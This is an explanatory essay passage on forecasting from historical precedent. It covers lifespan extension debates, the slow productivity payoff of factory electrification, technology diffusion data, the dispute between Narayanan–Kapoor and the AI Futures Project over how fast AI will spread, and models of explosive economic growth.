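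The effect on income is disputed even for the past. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the spread of penicillin, DDT and other new ways of controlling disease from the 1940s. Life expectancy rose most in countries where the diseases now being controlled had killed many people, for reasons that had little to do with those countries' economic growth. A 1 per cent rise in life expectancy increased the population by 1.7 to 2 per cent but had a much smaller effect on total output. Acemoglu and Johnson found no evidence that it raised income per person.

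David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink objected that this result depends on assuming that a country's initial health has no effect on its later growth. The countries that gained most had been the least healthy, and their poor health may have held back growth for years afterwards. In *Life expectancy and economic growth* (2011), Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde argued that the effect of longer lives depends on whether births have started to fall. Longer lives mainly increase the population before then, but afterwards they slow population growth, encourage education and raise incomes.

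Rich countries are well past that point, but this gives little support to the case for a longer lifespan. Medicine in the 1940s saved many infants, who needed food and schooling for years before they could work, while slowing ageing would keep trained adults at work for longer. We can therefore learn little about slower ageing from the evidence, whichever side is right about the 1940s.

Schooling also lengthened as people lived longer, and a popular explanation is that education pays better when people have more years in which to use it. In *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Supply* (2009), Moshe Hazan argued that this explanation holds only if people work more hours over their lives. He found that successive generations of American men born between 1840 and 1970 worked fewer, because they started later, retired earlier and had shorter working weeks. Cervellati and Sunde replied in 2013 that better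 odds of surviving the working years can make more schooling worthwhile even when total hours fall.

Hazan's finding is more useful than the evidence on births for forecasting the effects of a doubled lifespan, because retirement is a choice that adults make about their own later years. As lives lengthened and wages rose, people took much of the gain as leisure. A forecaster therefore can't assume that careers will lengthen to 100 years just because people are fit enough. Someone who works for 40 years and lives to 160 has to spread the pay over 135 adult years, which leaves about 30 per cent of the yearly wage to live on if we ignore interest, compared with 73 per cent for someone who dies at 80. If wages rose two and a half times, people could retire at 65, live to 160 and consume as much as they do today, which they might prefer to working another 60 years.

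### Precedent as a moral argument

People also use past gains to argue that longer lives would be good. Almost everyone is glad of the years medicine has already added, which suggests they would be glad of more. The President's Council on Bioethics made the best-known argument against this reasoning, though it also called the moral case for longer life strong, perhaps enough to overwhelm every objection.

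Its main worry was that people might live less well without the knowledge that their time is short, which is part of what makes them live well now. With death a century away, they might commit themselves less fully to their work and families and put things off. They might want fewer children, whom the council described as "one answer to mortality". They might also fear death more, since an accident would take so many more years from them. Each person would have good reason to take the treatment, but if everyone took it, society might become rigid and uninterested in the young. Kass went further in his own essay, quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*, and urged readers to resist "the siren song of the conquest of aging and death".

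Sandel challenged an early version of this case at the March 2003 meeting. According to the *Beyond Therapy* transcript, he accepted the predicted effects for the sake of argument and asked why a life expectancy of 78 should be just right. If the approach of death spurs people to achieve things, then a life expectancy of 48, as it was a century earlier, should have spurred them more. If innovation needs a quick turnover of generations, an even quicker one should be better. He said that anyone who would not wish for shorter lives on these grounds seems to give "undue moral weight to the given", unless there is some reason to think that all these virtues are at their best now.

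The columnist Charles Krauthammer relied more directly on precedent. He said that society had just lived through the greatest increase in life expectancy in history, and that the experiment had gone well. Kass doubted that this precedent was adequate, because none of the gains had come from changing the process of ageing and few people were living longer than anyone had before. Sandel then said that, unlike Krauthammer, he had not argued that people would adapt to very long lives because they had adapted to moderately long ones. He agreed that his own question was not conclusive, since someone could answer it by deciding that lives are already too long.

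The council rejected that conclusion in its final report, published that October. It said it would not shorten lives even if it could, and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. But it argued that the earlier gains had prevented premature deaths and let more people complete a natural span, whereas slowing ageing would change the span itself, so past changes were "not an adequate guide". It also admitted that nobody had properly studied the social effects of the earlier gains.

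Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord turned Sandel's question into a general method in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, they owe an explanation of why the present value is better than any nearby one. Without an explanation, we should suspect that they prefer it only because they are used to it. A good explanation might be that evolution has already produced the best value, or that the change itself would be costly or risky.

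The council's reply answers Krauthammer, whose argument assumes that the next gain will resemble past ones, but it doesn't answer the reversal test, which doesn't rely on any past case. To respect the council's distinction, we can hold premature deaths constant and ask whether the world would be better if people aged faster and completed a natural span of 60 years. The council's arguments suggest some benefits, such as more urgency and quicker succession, but hardly anyone would accept the trade.

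The council's partial explanation is that people now usually live long enough to know their grandchildren, and the generations take turns at running things. This describes what is valuable about the present arrangement but doesn't show that people who also knew their great-great-grandchildren would lose it. The evolutionary explanation of ageing doesn't help either. Gems (2011), in *Tragedy and delight*, explains that natural selection acts only weakly on what happens late in life, so harmful effects of genes accumulate there. On this theory, ageing has no function, and there is no reason to think its rate evolved for our benefit.

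Gems also argues that preventing early deaths is not sharply different from slowing ageing. Eradicating smallpox must have increased the number of people with Alzheimer's disease, because more people lived long enough to develop it. Every success against a fatal disease postpones illness, and slowing ageing would do the same. He concedes that a lifespan of 150 years would change human life in ways that many people find unnerving, but thinks that relieving suffering matters more and that we may have to accept very long lives as a side effect. He also finds it unsettling that the argument would apply at any lifespan. People who lived to 112 would still die of the diseases of ageing, so the case for slowing ageing further would be as strong as before.

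Dresser suggested that people could object to longer lives without treating the present as ideal by appealing to limits that don't depend on what people are used to, such as natural resources. Such an objection has to be backed by the population arithmetic, and its strength would depend heavily on how many children people had. Another objection is that the transition would bring sixty years with almost no retirements, which would be hard on the young whatever the ideal lifespan is. That is a reason to change the rules on tenure and pensions before the treatment arrives, and perhaps to introduce the treatment gradually, but it doesn't show that people should go on dying at 80.

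## Using the spread of earlier technologies to forecast AI

Economists who compare AI with electricity expect AI's effects to be large but slow to arrive. Electric motors first drove machinery in an American factory in about 1883, but U.S. manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. AI's effects may also take decades if the causes of that delay still apply, but they would come sooner than the comparison suggests if AI can remove those causes.

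### Why electricity took forty years

In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned an iron shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the main shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

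The first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the shafts that already drove their machines. In 1895 a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. An owner could then stop one department while another kept working, and typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving made little difference to total costs.

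The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. This was expensive, because the motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one. But it let owners remove the shafts and rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order they were used, run cranes overhead, let in daylight, and add a department without stopping the others. F. B. Crocker told a meeting of engineers in 1901 that manufacturers who had switched to electric driving often reported 20 or 30 per cent more output with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have made the change even if the motors had used several times as much power as the shafts.

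Engineers therefore knew by 1901 what the new arrangement could do, but most factories did not have it until after the First World War. The productivity figures below come from the index that Devine reproduces.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% |
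| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% |

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the slow spread of electric motors in factories to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. In 1900, about 21 years after Edison's light bulb, electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Computing in 1990 was 21 years past Intel's first memory chip, an age at which electricity had shown little of its eventual effect.

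Several things slowed the electrification of factories. Owners did not want to scrap working plants built around shafts, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, consider this the main reason for the slow start. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for separate motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power came late too. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for most of their motors themselves, and regional utilities cut their rates substantially only between 1914 and 1917. Many owners also needed expert help. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge, because the gains from electrification were not automatic.

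The surge of the 1920s also had a cause largely unrelated to electricity. Before 1914 more than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States. War and then legislation ended this, and by the 1920s hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright argue that the surge was so large because these changes in the labour market coincided with the rebuilding of factories. With a different immigration law, the same motors might have produced a smaller or later surge, so the forty years are a poor measure of how long electrification takes by itself.

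The economist Krugman accepts electrification as a good precedent but would give two others equal weight. One is the boom after the Second World War, when productivity grew fast without any radical new technology. The other is the boom that computers eventually produced in the 1990s, which ended disappointingly soon. David's comparison helped economists anticipate that computers would be slow to raise productivity, but it did not help them predict how long the gains would last.

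### How long technologies take to reach a country

Electricity reached American factories almost as soon as inventors made it usable, but most countries have waited much longer for new technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and estimated an average lag of 41 years. Both papers found that the lag has shortened. Railways and telegrams often took many decades to reach a country, while computers and mobile phones came much sooner.

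The date a technology arrives in a country is a poor guide to how much people there then use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) treats the two separately. Curves of a technology's use over time have about the same shape in different countries, but late arrival shifts the curve to the right and lower use shifts it down. The World Intellectual Property Organization estimates that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones.

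Lags in use can also be long. Uruguay's electricity use in 1990 was at a level the United States had passed in 1949, 41 years earlier. Spain's use of personal computers in 2002 was 13 years behind that of the United States. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4 per cent a year, which halves the gap in 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

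Extending these trends to AI suggests it will arrive almost everywhere at once. That is roughly what happened, since in most countries anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. But American factories had almost no adoption lag for electricity, and the gains still took forty years to appear. Shorter adoption lags are therefore good evidence about access to AI but much weaker evidence about when it will raise output.

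### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow effects is an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, rely on the record of general-purpose technologies over the past two centuries. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own limit on speed. Electrification went through similar stages. The AI examples below come from the slides for Narayanan's World Bank conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

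| Stage | Example in AI | Counterpart in electrification | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | The dynamo and the motor | Researchers crowding around popular ideas; the cost of experiments on people |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | AI code editors | Lathes with their own motors | Making a product reliable where mistakes are costly |
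| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | A motor in place of the steam engine | How fast users learn |
| Adaptation, the later part of diffusion | Extreme personalisation | The rebuilt factory | How fast organisations and laws change |

Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on innovation. A chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times in a few hours, but developers had to improve self-driving cars on real roads. Each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions and collect slightly better data. Because crashes kill people, developers could expand testing only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades.

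Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for a limit on adoption includes their study of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical models. A newer tool, widely sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

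*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, argues that organisations and laws change slowest and least predictably. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The guide adds that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while the bottleneck is a regulation or another outside constraint. In law and scientific research, competitors may also use AI mainly to outdo each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

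The guide to "AI as Normal Technology" corrects some common misreadings of the essay. The essay compares AI to electricity and does not use "normal" to mean trivial or predictable. It also does not predict that AI will stop improving. It argues that benefits and harms come from using AI, so even very fast progress in the laboratory would affect society gradually. People's disappointment with GPT-5 was therefore not evidence for the essay, and a breakthrough would not be evidence against it.

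This makes the thesis hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say its core is "almost tautological" to many readers, and they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. They also limit how far ahead it applies. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. Likewise, they do not claim to know what would follow the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today.

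### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes nearly every step of this argument. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people. The group expects AI systems to begin improving themselves within two to ten years of 2025, but some of its more specific objections don't depend on this forecast.

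One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast a technology spreads. Before a hospital could use a sepsis tool, it had to hold long meetings, pay the maker millions of dollars and train its doctors. ChatGPT required none of this, so doctors just began using it. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. It attributes this speed to how chatbots differ from earlier software. A lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal, without installing a new system or learning how it works.

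The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. People spend a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed retailing, and a government could base a disastrous policy on a single conversation with a chatbot. The group cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories face little regulation and understand the technology better than anyone. If AI made their research much faster, the resulting systems could become extremely capable even if hospitals were slow to adopt AI. The laboratories could then use those systems to overcome the remaining barriers, including by influencing bureaucracies. The group grants that adoption is harder in factories, which need robots and new equipment.

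On what limits the pace of AI, the AI Futures Project observes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars needed two decades because the software learned far less from each hour on the road. It therefore attributes the delay to a limitation of present AI that later systems may not share. It is also not reassured by the prediction that machines will take over AI research gradually, since exponential growth is gradual too. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that diffusion will be slow where safety is at stake but argues that the essay still understates how much change AI could bring.

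Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. They also read the evidence on doctors differently. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

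The figures of 76 and 12 per cent come from different questions, so they can't both describe how often doctors let AI influence their treatment of patients. Neither shows how often the chatbot's answer changed a decision. Either side can therefore cite a single survey percentage if nobody checks exactly what the respondents had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not reply to the AI Futures Project point by point, because they thought the two sides did not agree on what their disagreement was about. The AI Futures Project treats AI self-improvement as the central question, but it matters much less to Narayanan and Kapoor because the obstacles they describe lie outside the AI system, and a better design would not remove them.

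### Who does the adapting

Under both accounts, someone has to reorganize work before a new technology brings benefits. People did this in every earlier case, so the speed of human adaptation is a basic parameter of how those technologies spread. The dispute is over whether AI systems could do enough of the reorganizing themselves to make the historical delays irrelevant.

The history of electrification suggests which delays AI could shorten. Redesigning lathes and working out new factory layouts were mental work, and so was the advice that Detroit Edison's engineers gave. An AI that could do such work well would shorten these delays. It might also help companies replace old software sooner than factories could replace old machines, since software takes up no floor space and needs no steel. But factories also waited for power stations, and AI still depends on data centres and electricity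 supply. Better thinking would not have changed the immigration laws of the 1920s either, unless it had persuaded voters and legislators.

The arithmetic is simple:

time to adapt = (time spent on thinking work ÷ AI speed-up) + all other time

Suppose an industry would take 30 years to adapt without AI's help, and thinking work accounts for 18 of them. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the industry needs 1.8 + 12, or about 14 years. A hundredfold speed-up saves less than two more years, because the other 12 remain. If thinking work accounts for only 6 of the 30 years, a tenfold speed-up still leaves almost 25. The forecast therefore depends far more on how much of the delay AI can affect than on exactly how fast the AI is.

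Narayanan and Kapoor in effect expect AI to take a long time to finish spreading. They also want it to spread slowly, at least where mistakes would be dangerous, and call their essay as much a prescription as a prediction. The AI Futures Project denies that the remaining time is fixed. If a new company can build itself around AI and take customers from established companies, their slowness doesn't hold back the industry. An AI system that was very good at persuasion or engineering might shorten even the delays caused by law and construction.

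We can't tell from the history of electricity how much of the delay faster thinking would have removed, because engineers, managers and legislators all worked at human speed. Devine's account shows that thinking work was a large part of the delay, but also that experts understood the benefits of separate motors some twenty years before most factories had them, so knowledge was clearly not the only thing missing in those years. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor, though less than it may seem. Knowing that a rebuilt factory would produce more is different from having detailed plans for each factory, and engineers who could draw them up were scarce.

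### What the figures measure

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different things. Some measure access, meaning whether someone can use the technology or has tried it. Others measure intensity, which is how much of their work people do with it, or output, which is how much more they produce as a result. Electricity was widely available long before people did much of their work with it or produced much more because of it.

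Access to AI has spread faster than access to the personal computer did. In August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Personal computers took three years from their first mass-market release to reach 20 per cent. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that computers were expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free. ChatGPT had about 100 million users after two months and, by their figure, 200 million a year later, which they took as a sign that growth slows once curious people have tried it. Growth later picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put weekly users at 800 million.

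Companies have adopted AI more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses US Census Bureau survey figures showing that 18 per cent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, half of firms will use AI in early 2031. If it follows an S-curve fitted to those two figures, they will reach half around the end of 2029. Electric motors took ten years to go from 25 to 53 per cent of factory power, so AI is spreading perhaps two to three times as fast. This comparison is between different kinds of quantity, because a firm can count as an AI user if one department drafts emails with it, whereas motors were counted by the power they could deliver.

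Figures on **intensity** are scarcer. The 40 per cent of adults who used generative AI in August 2024 did so for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That estimate is two years old, and the share has probably risen. Even the 2024 share was larger than electricity's at a later stage. In 1889, six years after the first factory used a motor, electric motors made up about 0.3 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery. The comparison holds if AI's start is dated to 2017, when researchers published the transformer, because electricity's share was still below 5 per cent after 16 years. If AI's count starts at Dartmouth in 1956, which makes its spread look slow, electricity's should start with Michael Faraday's first motor in 1821.

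Revenue is another sign of how intensively people use AI, because they rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Even the highest figure is about 0.2 per cent of American output, but that share is a poor guide to AI's eventual effect. Fuel or electricity made up at most about 3 per cent of factories' costs, yet the factories that rebuilt around electricity could produce 20 or 30 per cent more.

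**Output** has changed least. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Electricity had no visible effect on manufacturing productivity at the same age, so an unchanged share less than four years after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that AI's effect will stay small.

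Programming shows all three speeds in one occupation. In 2025 the head of Microsoft said that AI wrote 30 per cent of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure does not measure AI's share of the effort. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers more widely and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's description of their research in September 2026. But releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

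| | AI | Electricity or the personal computer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 40% of American adults within 2 years | Computers: 20% within 3 years |
| Intensity | 0.5–3.5% of working hours after about 2 years | Electricity: 0.3% of factory drive capacity after 6 years |
| Output | 37% of companies report some effect on profit after almost 4 years | Electricity: no surge in productivity for more than 30 years |

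AI is ahead of the older technologies in each row, but the figures do not show that the delay between use and output has disappeared, because the gap between coding and releases is like the one factory owners found when they put a motor on an old shaft. Both sides can explain the record so far. The AI Futures Project expected laboratories to adopt AI first, and its forecast does not need other industries to change quickly before AI improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expected rapid deployment and slow results.

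### What would favour each side

Observing how long adaptation takes, and who does it, would be more useful than tracking user numbers and benchmark scores. Both sides expect those to rise, so increases would not settle the matter.

OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them apply its models, much as Detroit Edison did with motors. If AI companies have to add engineers with every new customer, people are still doing the adapting, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI agents take over that work, and companies go from a first trial to higher output in months, that would support the AI Futures Project's view.

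New companies are also worth watching, because utilities sold electric drive more easily to firms building new plants than to those that already had their own generators. If firms founded around AI quickly take customers from established ones, an industry can change before its slowest firms adopt AI. If the new firms use AI heavily but grow no faster than earlier start-ups, the obstacles are probably outside the firm, in regulation, customers' habits or physical supply.

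Law and regulation constrain the adoption of software relatively little, so if AI can do the reorganising, the gap between code and finished products should close first in software. A rise in releases and downloads in step with the amount of code would support the AI Futures Project. Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case if AI writes nearly all the code by 2029 but the use of new software grows no faster than before, because software is the industry least favourable to their view.

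Rapid change in hospitals, courts and air traffic control would show that more capable AI can overcome even the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor say lie outside the technology. Continued delay would show much less, because the AI Futures Project expects some institutions to lag and thinks those institutions matter little to the outcome.

The AI Futures Project puts the start of AI self-improvement between 2027 and 2035, so several more years of slow results would be compatible with its view. Narayanan and Kapoor name no year by which AI should have transformed the economy. An early surge in output would therefore damage their forecast sooner than a continued delay could damage their opponents'.

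## Using the history of economic growth to forecast AI

Adoption figures show how fast AI is reaching people and firms, but not how fast the economy could grow once it has. The history of growth supports two very different forecasts. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. If that continues, Americans in 2100 will be about four times as rich as they are now. But growth in world output has accelerated over the past ten thousand years, and if that pattern continues, the world economy will be growing by 30 per cent a year within a few decades, fast enough to double in less than three years.

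Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compared the two records and defined growth above 30 per cent a year as "explosive". By his figures, world output first grew by more than 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3 per cent around 1400, and by more than 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took over 6,000 years, the second took about 500, and a third would bring the rate to 30 per cent.

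Part of the contrast arises because the 2 per cent is growth in output per person in a leading country, while total world output also rises when the population grows or poor countries catch up. But output per person in England, France and the United States has also accelerated over the centuries, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the whole contrast.

Surveying economists doesn't settle which growth record to use. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, experts expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all of them were at least 90 per cent sure that it would average less than 5 per cent. The organisers had given them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but no information about the longer record or AI. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* looked at both records and found it unclear which one should guide a forecast.

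### Growth eras

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides history into a few eras of steady growth, with a jump between each era and the next. It fits these eras to estimates of world output going back two million years, and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

| What was growing | Doubling time | Start of the era | Speed relative to the era before |
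|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting economies | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming economies | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 250 times |
| Industrial economies | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times |

If the next jump is as large as one of these three, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" such an era could begin within a century.

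The estimate depends heavily on how Hanson joined the eras together, though it looks precise because the three jumps happen to be similar in size. The version in the table lets industry blend slowly with farming, so it dates the industrial era from 2020, 20 years after he was writing, and gives it a doubling time of 6.3 years when output was actually doubling about every 15. Hanson attributed this to a long transition that was still under way. Another version, in which he simply added the eras up, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. In that version, the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

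Hanson also suggested that jumps might happen because a faster way of growing may need an economy of a certain size or density, or some technology that is still too expensive. This explanation is plausible for farming and industry, but it doesn't identify the next threshold.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did without eras and fitted a single curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out the random shocks that he also modelled, the idea is that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

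growth rate = c × (output)^B

Here c is a constant. The growth rate never changes if B is 0, but if B is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if B is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and so on. These times add up to 200 years, at which point output becomes infinite. Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

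He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the curve stops being accurate before then, because something it leaves out begins to matter. For example, new ideas take time to spread, and resources run short. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output shot up and then collapsed.

Roodman tested the curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date, simulating many possible futures, and checking where actual output fell among them. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least nine-tenths of the simulations, while all four observations since 1990 were low in the simulated range. The curve therefore underpredicted output during the Industrial Revolution and overpredicted it in recent decades. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year, which is also much slower than Hanson's six-year doubling.

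The older data are also poor. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so historians estimate output mostly from population, and the population figures are partly guesswork. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had fitted such a model conceded that the data are too poor for mathematics to be clearly more useful than verbal argument. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth describe a single large change around the Industrial Revolution. On that view, forecasters have no smooth acceleration to extend, but any who rule out another such change have to explain why.

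The economist Michael Kremer found evidence for gradual acceleration that doesn't depend on world totals by comparing five regions that had long been isolated from each other. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia, which had the most people, may also have had the best plants and animals to domesticate.

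### Why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating

Economists can explain both records with one theory, in which growth comes from new ideas. Factories can all use the same design, but each needs its own machines. Doubling the workers and machines therefore doubles output even without new designs, and if the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

In the model that Charles Jones published in 1995, new ideas come from researchers and become harder to find as technology advances:

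growth rate of technology = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

A is the level of technology, or how much an economy can produce with a given set of workers and machines. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up the discovery of ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant.

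Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^φ, which means that

long-run growth of technology = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of research effort

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use an estimate of 0.32 for λ ÷ φ in the American economy, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, technology improves by about 1.3 per cent a year if research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. A country can increase its research effort for a while by employing a larger share of its people as researchers. Once that share stops rising, effort can grow only as fast as the population.

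For most of history, population rose with output, as Malthus described, and a larger population produced more ideas. Those ideas raised output further, so growth accelerated. Once birth rates in the richer countries began to fall, around 1880, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth stopped accelerating.

The same change made an earlier forecast wrong. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

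Davidson considered whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas had become much harder to find. In several growth models, he found that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas as hard to find as they were. He concluded that the fall in birth rates was probably decisive, but accepted that nobody can be sure.

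If Jones is right, steady 2 per cent growth is less likely to continue than its history suggests. It occurred while the number of researchers was growing quickly, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century. Jones's model predicts that, without AI, economic growth will slow too. Davidson found this more plausible than another century of 2 per cent growth, because theories that produce steady growth usually need some quantity to have exactly the right value, with no reason why it should.

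### Buying researchers

If AI could do research, a firm could turn its profits into more researchers by buying chips, without waiting for anyone to be born and educated. Output would again increase the number of minds looking for ideas. Davidson's argument therefore required him to say whether "this time is different". He answered that returns to AI research would have to be far higher than returns to past research, but that the feedback producing them would be the same one that operated before 1880, except that growth would add machines instead of people.

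Whether that feedback would make growth accelerate depends on how strong it is. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A × K^β, where K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and β is how strongly output responds to it. Growth accelerates if

β + λ ÷ φ > 1

If an economy doubles both its capital, K, and its research effort, the extra capital multiplies output by 2^β, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by 2^(λ/φ). If β + λ/φ is greater than 1, output more than doubles, which pays for a proportionally larger round of investment next time.

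| What investment can increase | β | λ ÷ φ | Sum | Output after doubling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and research, but not workers | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.5 times |
| Everything, including workers | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.5 times |
| Workers and machines, with land and other fixed resources important | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 1.9 times |

The first row roughly represents the present economy, if labour has the weight of 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu assume elsewhere, and its growth doesn't accelerate. Growth does accelerate in the second row, as it would in any economy with β above 0.68. The third row uses an invented value to show that scarce land, energy or minerals could still prevent acceleration after AI had replaced every worker.

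The condition doesn't give a speed. It also relies on precedent, because Bloom and his colleagues estimated one of its numbers, λ ÷ φ, from an economy in which people did the research. AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they could be copies of one system, or less, since they could share results instantly. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their argument extends growth models well beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

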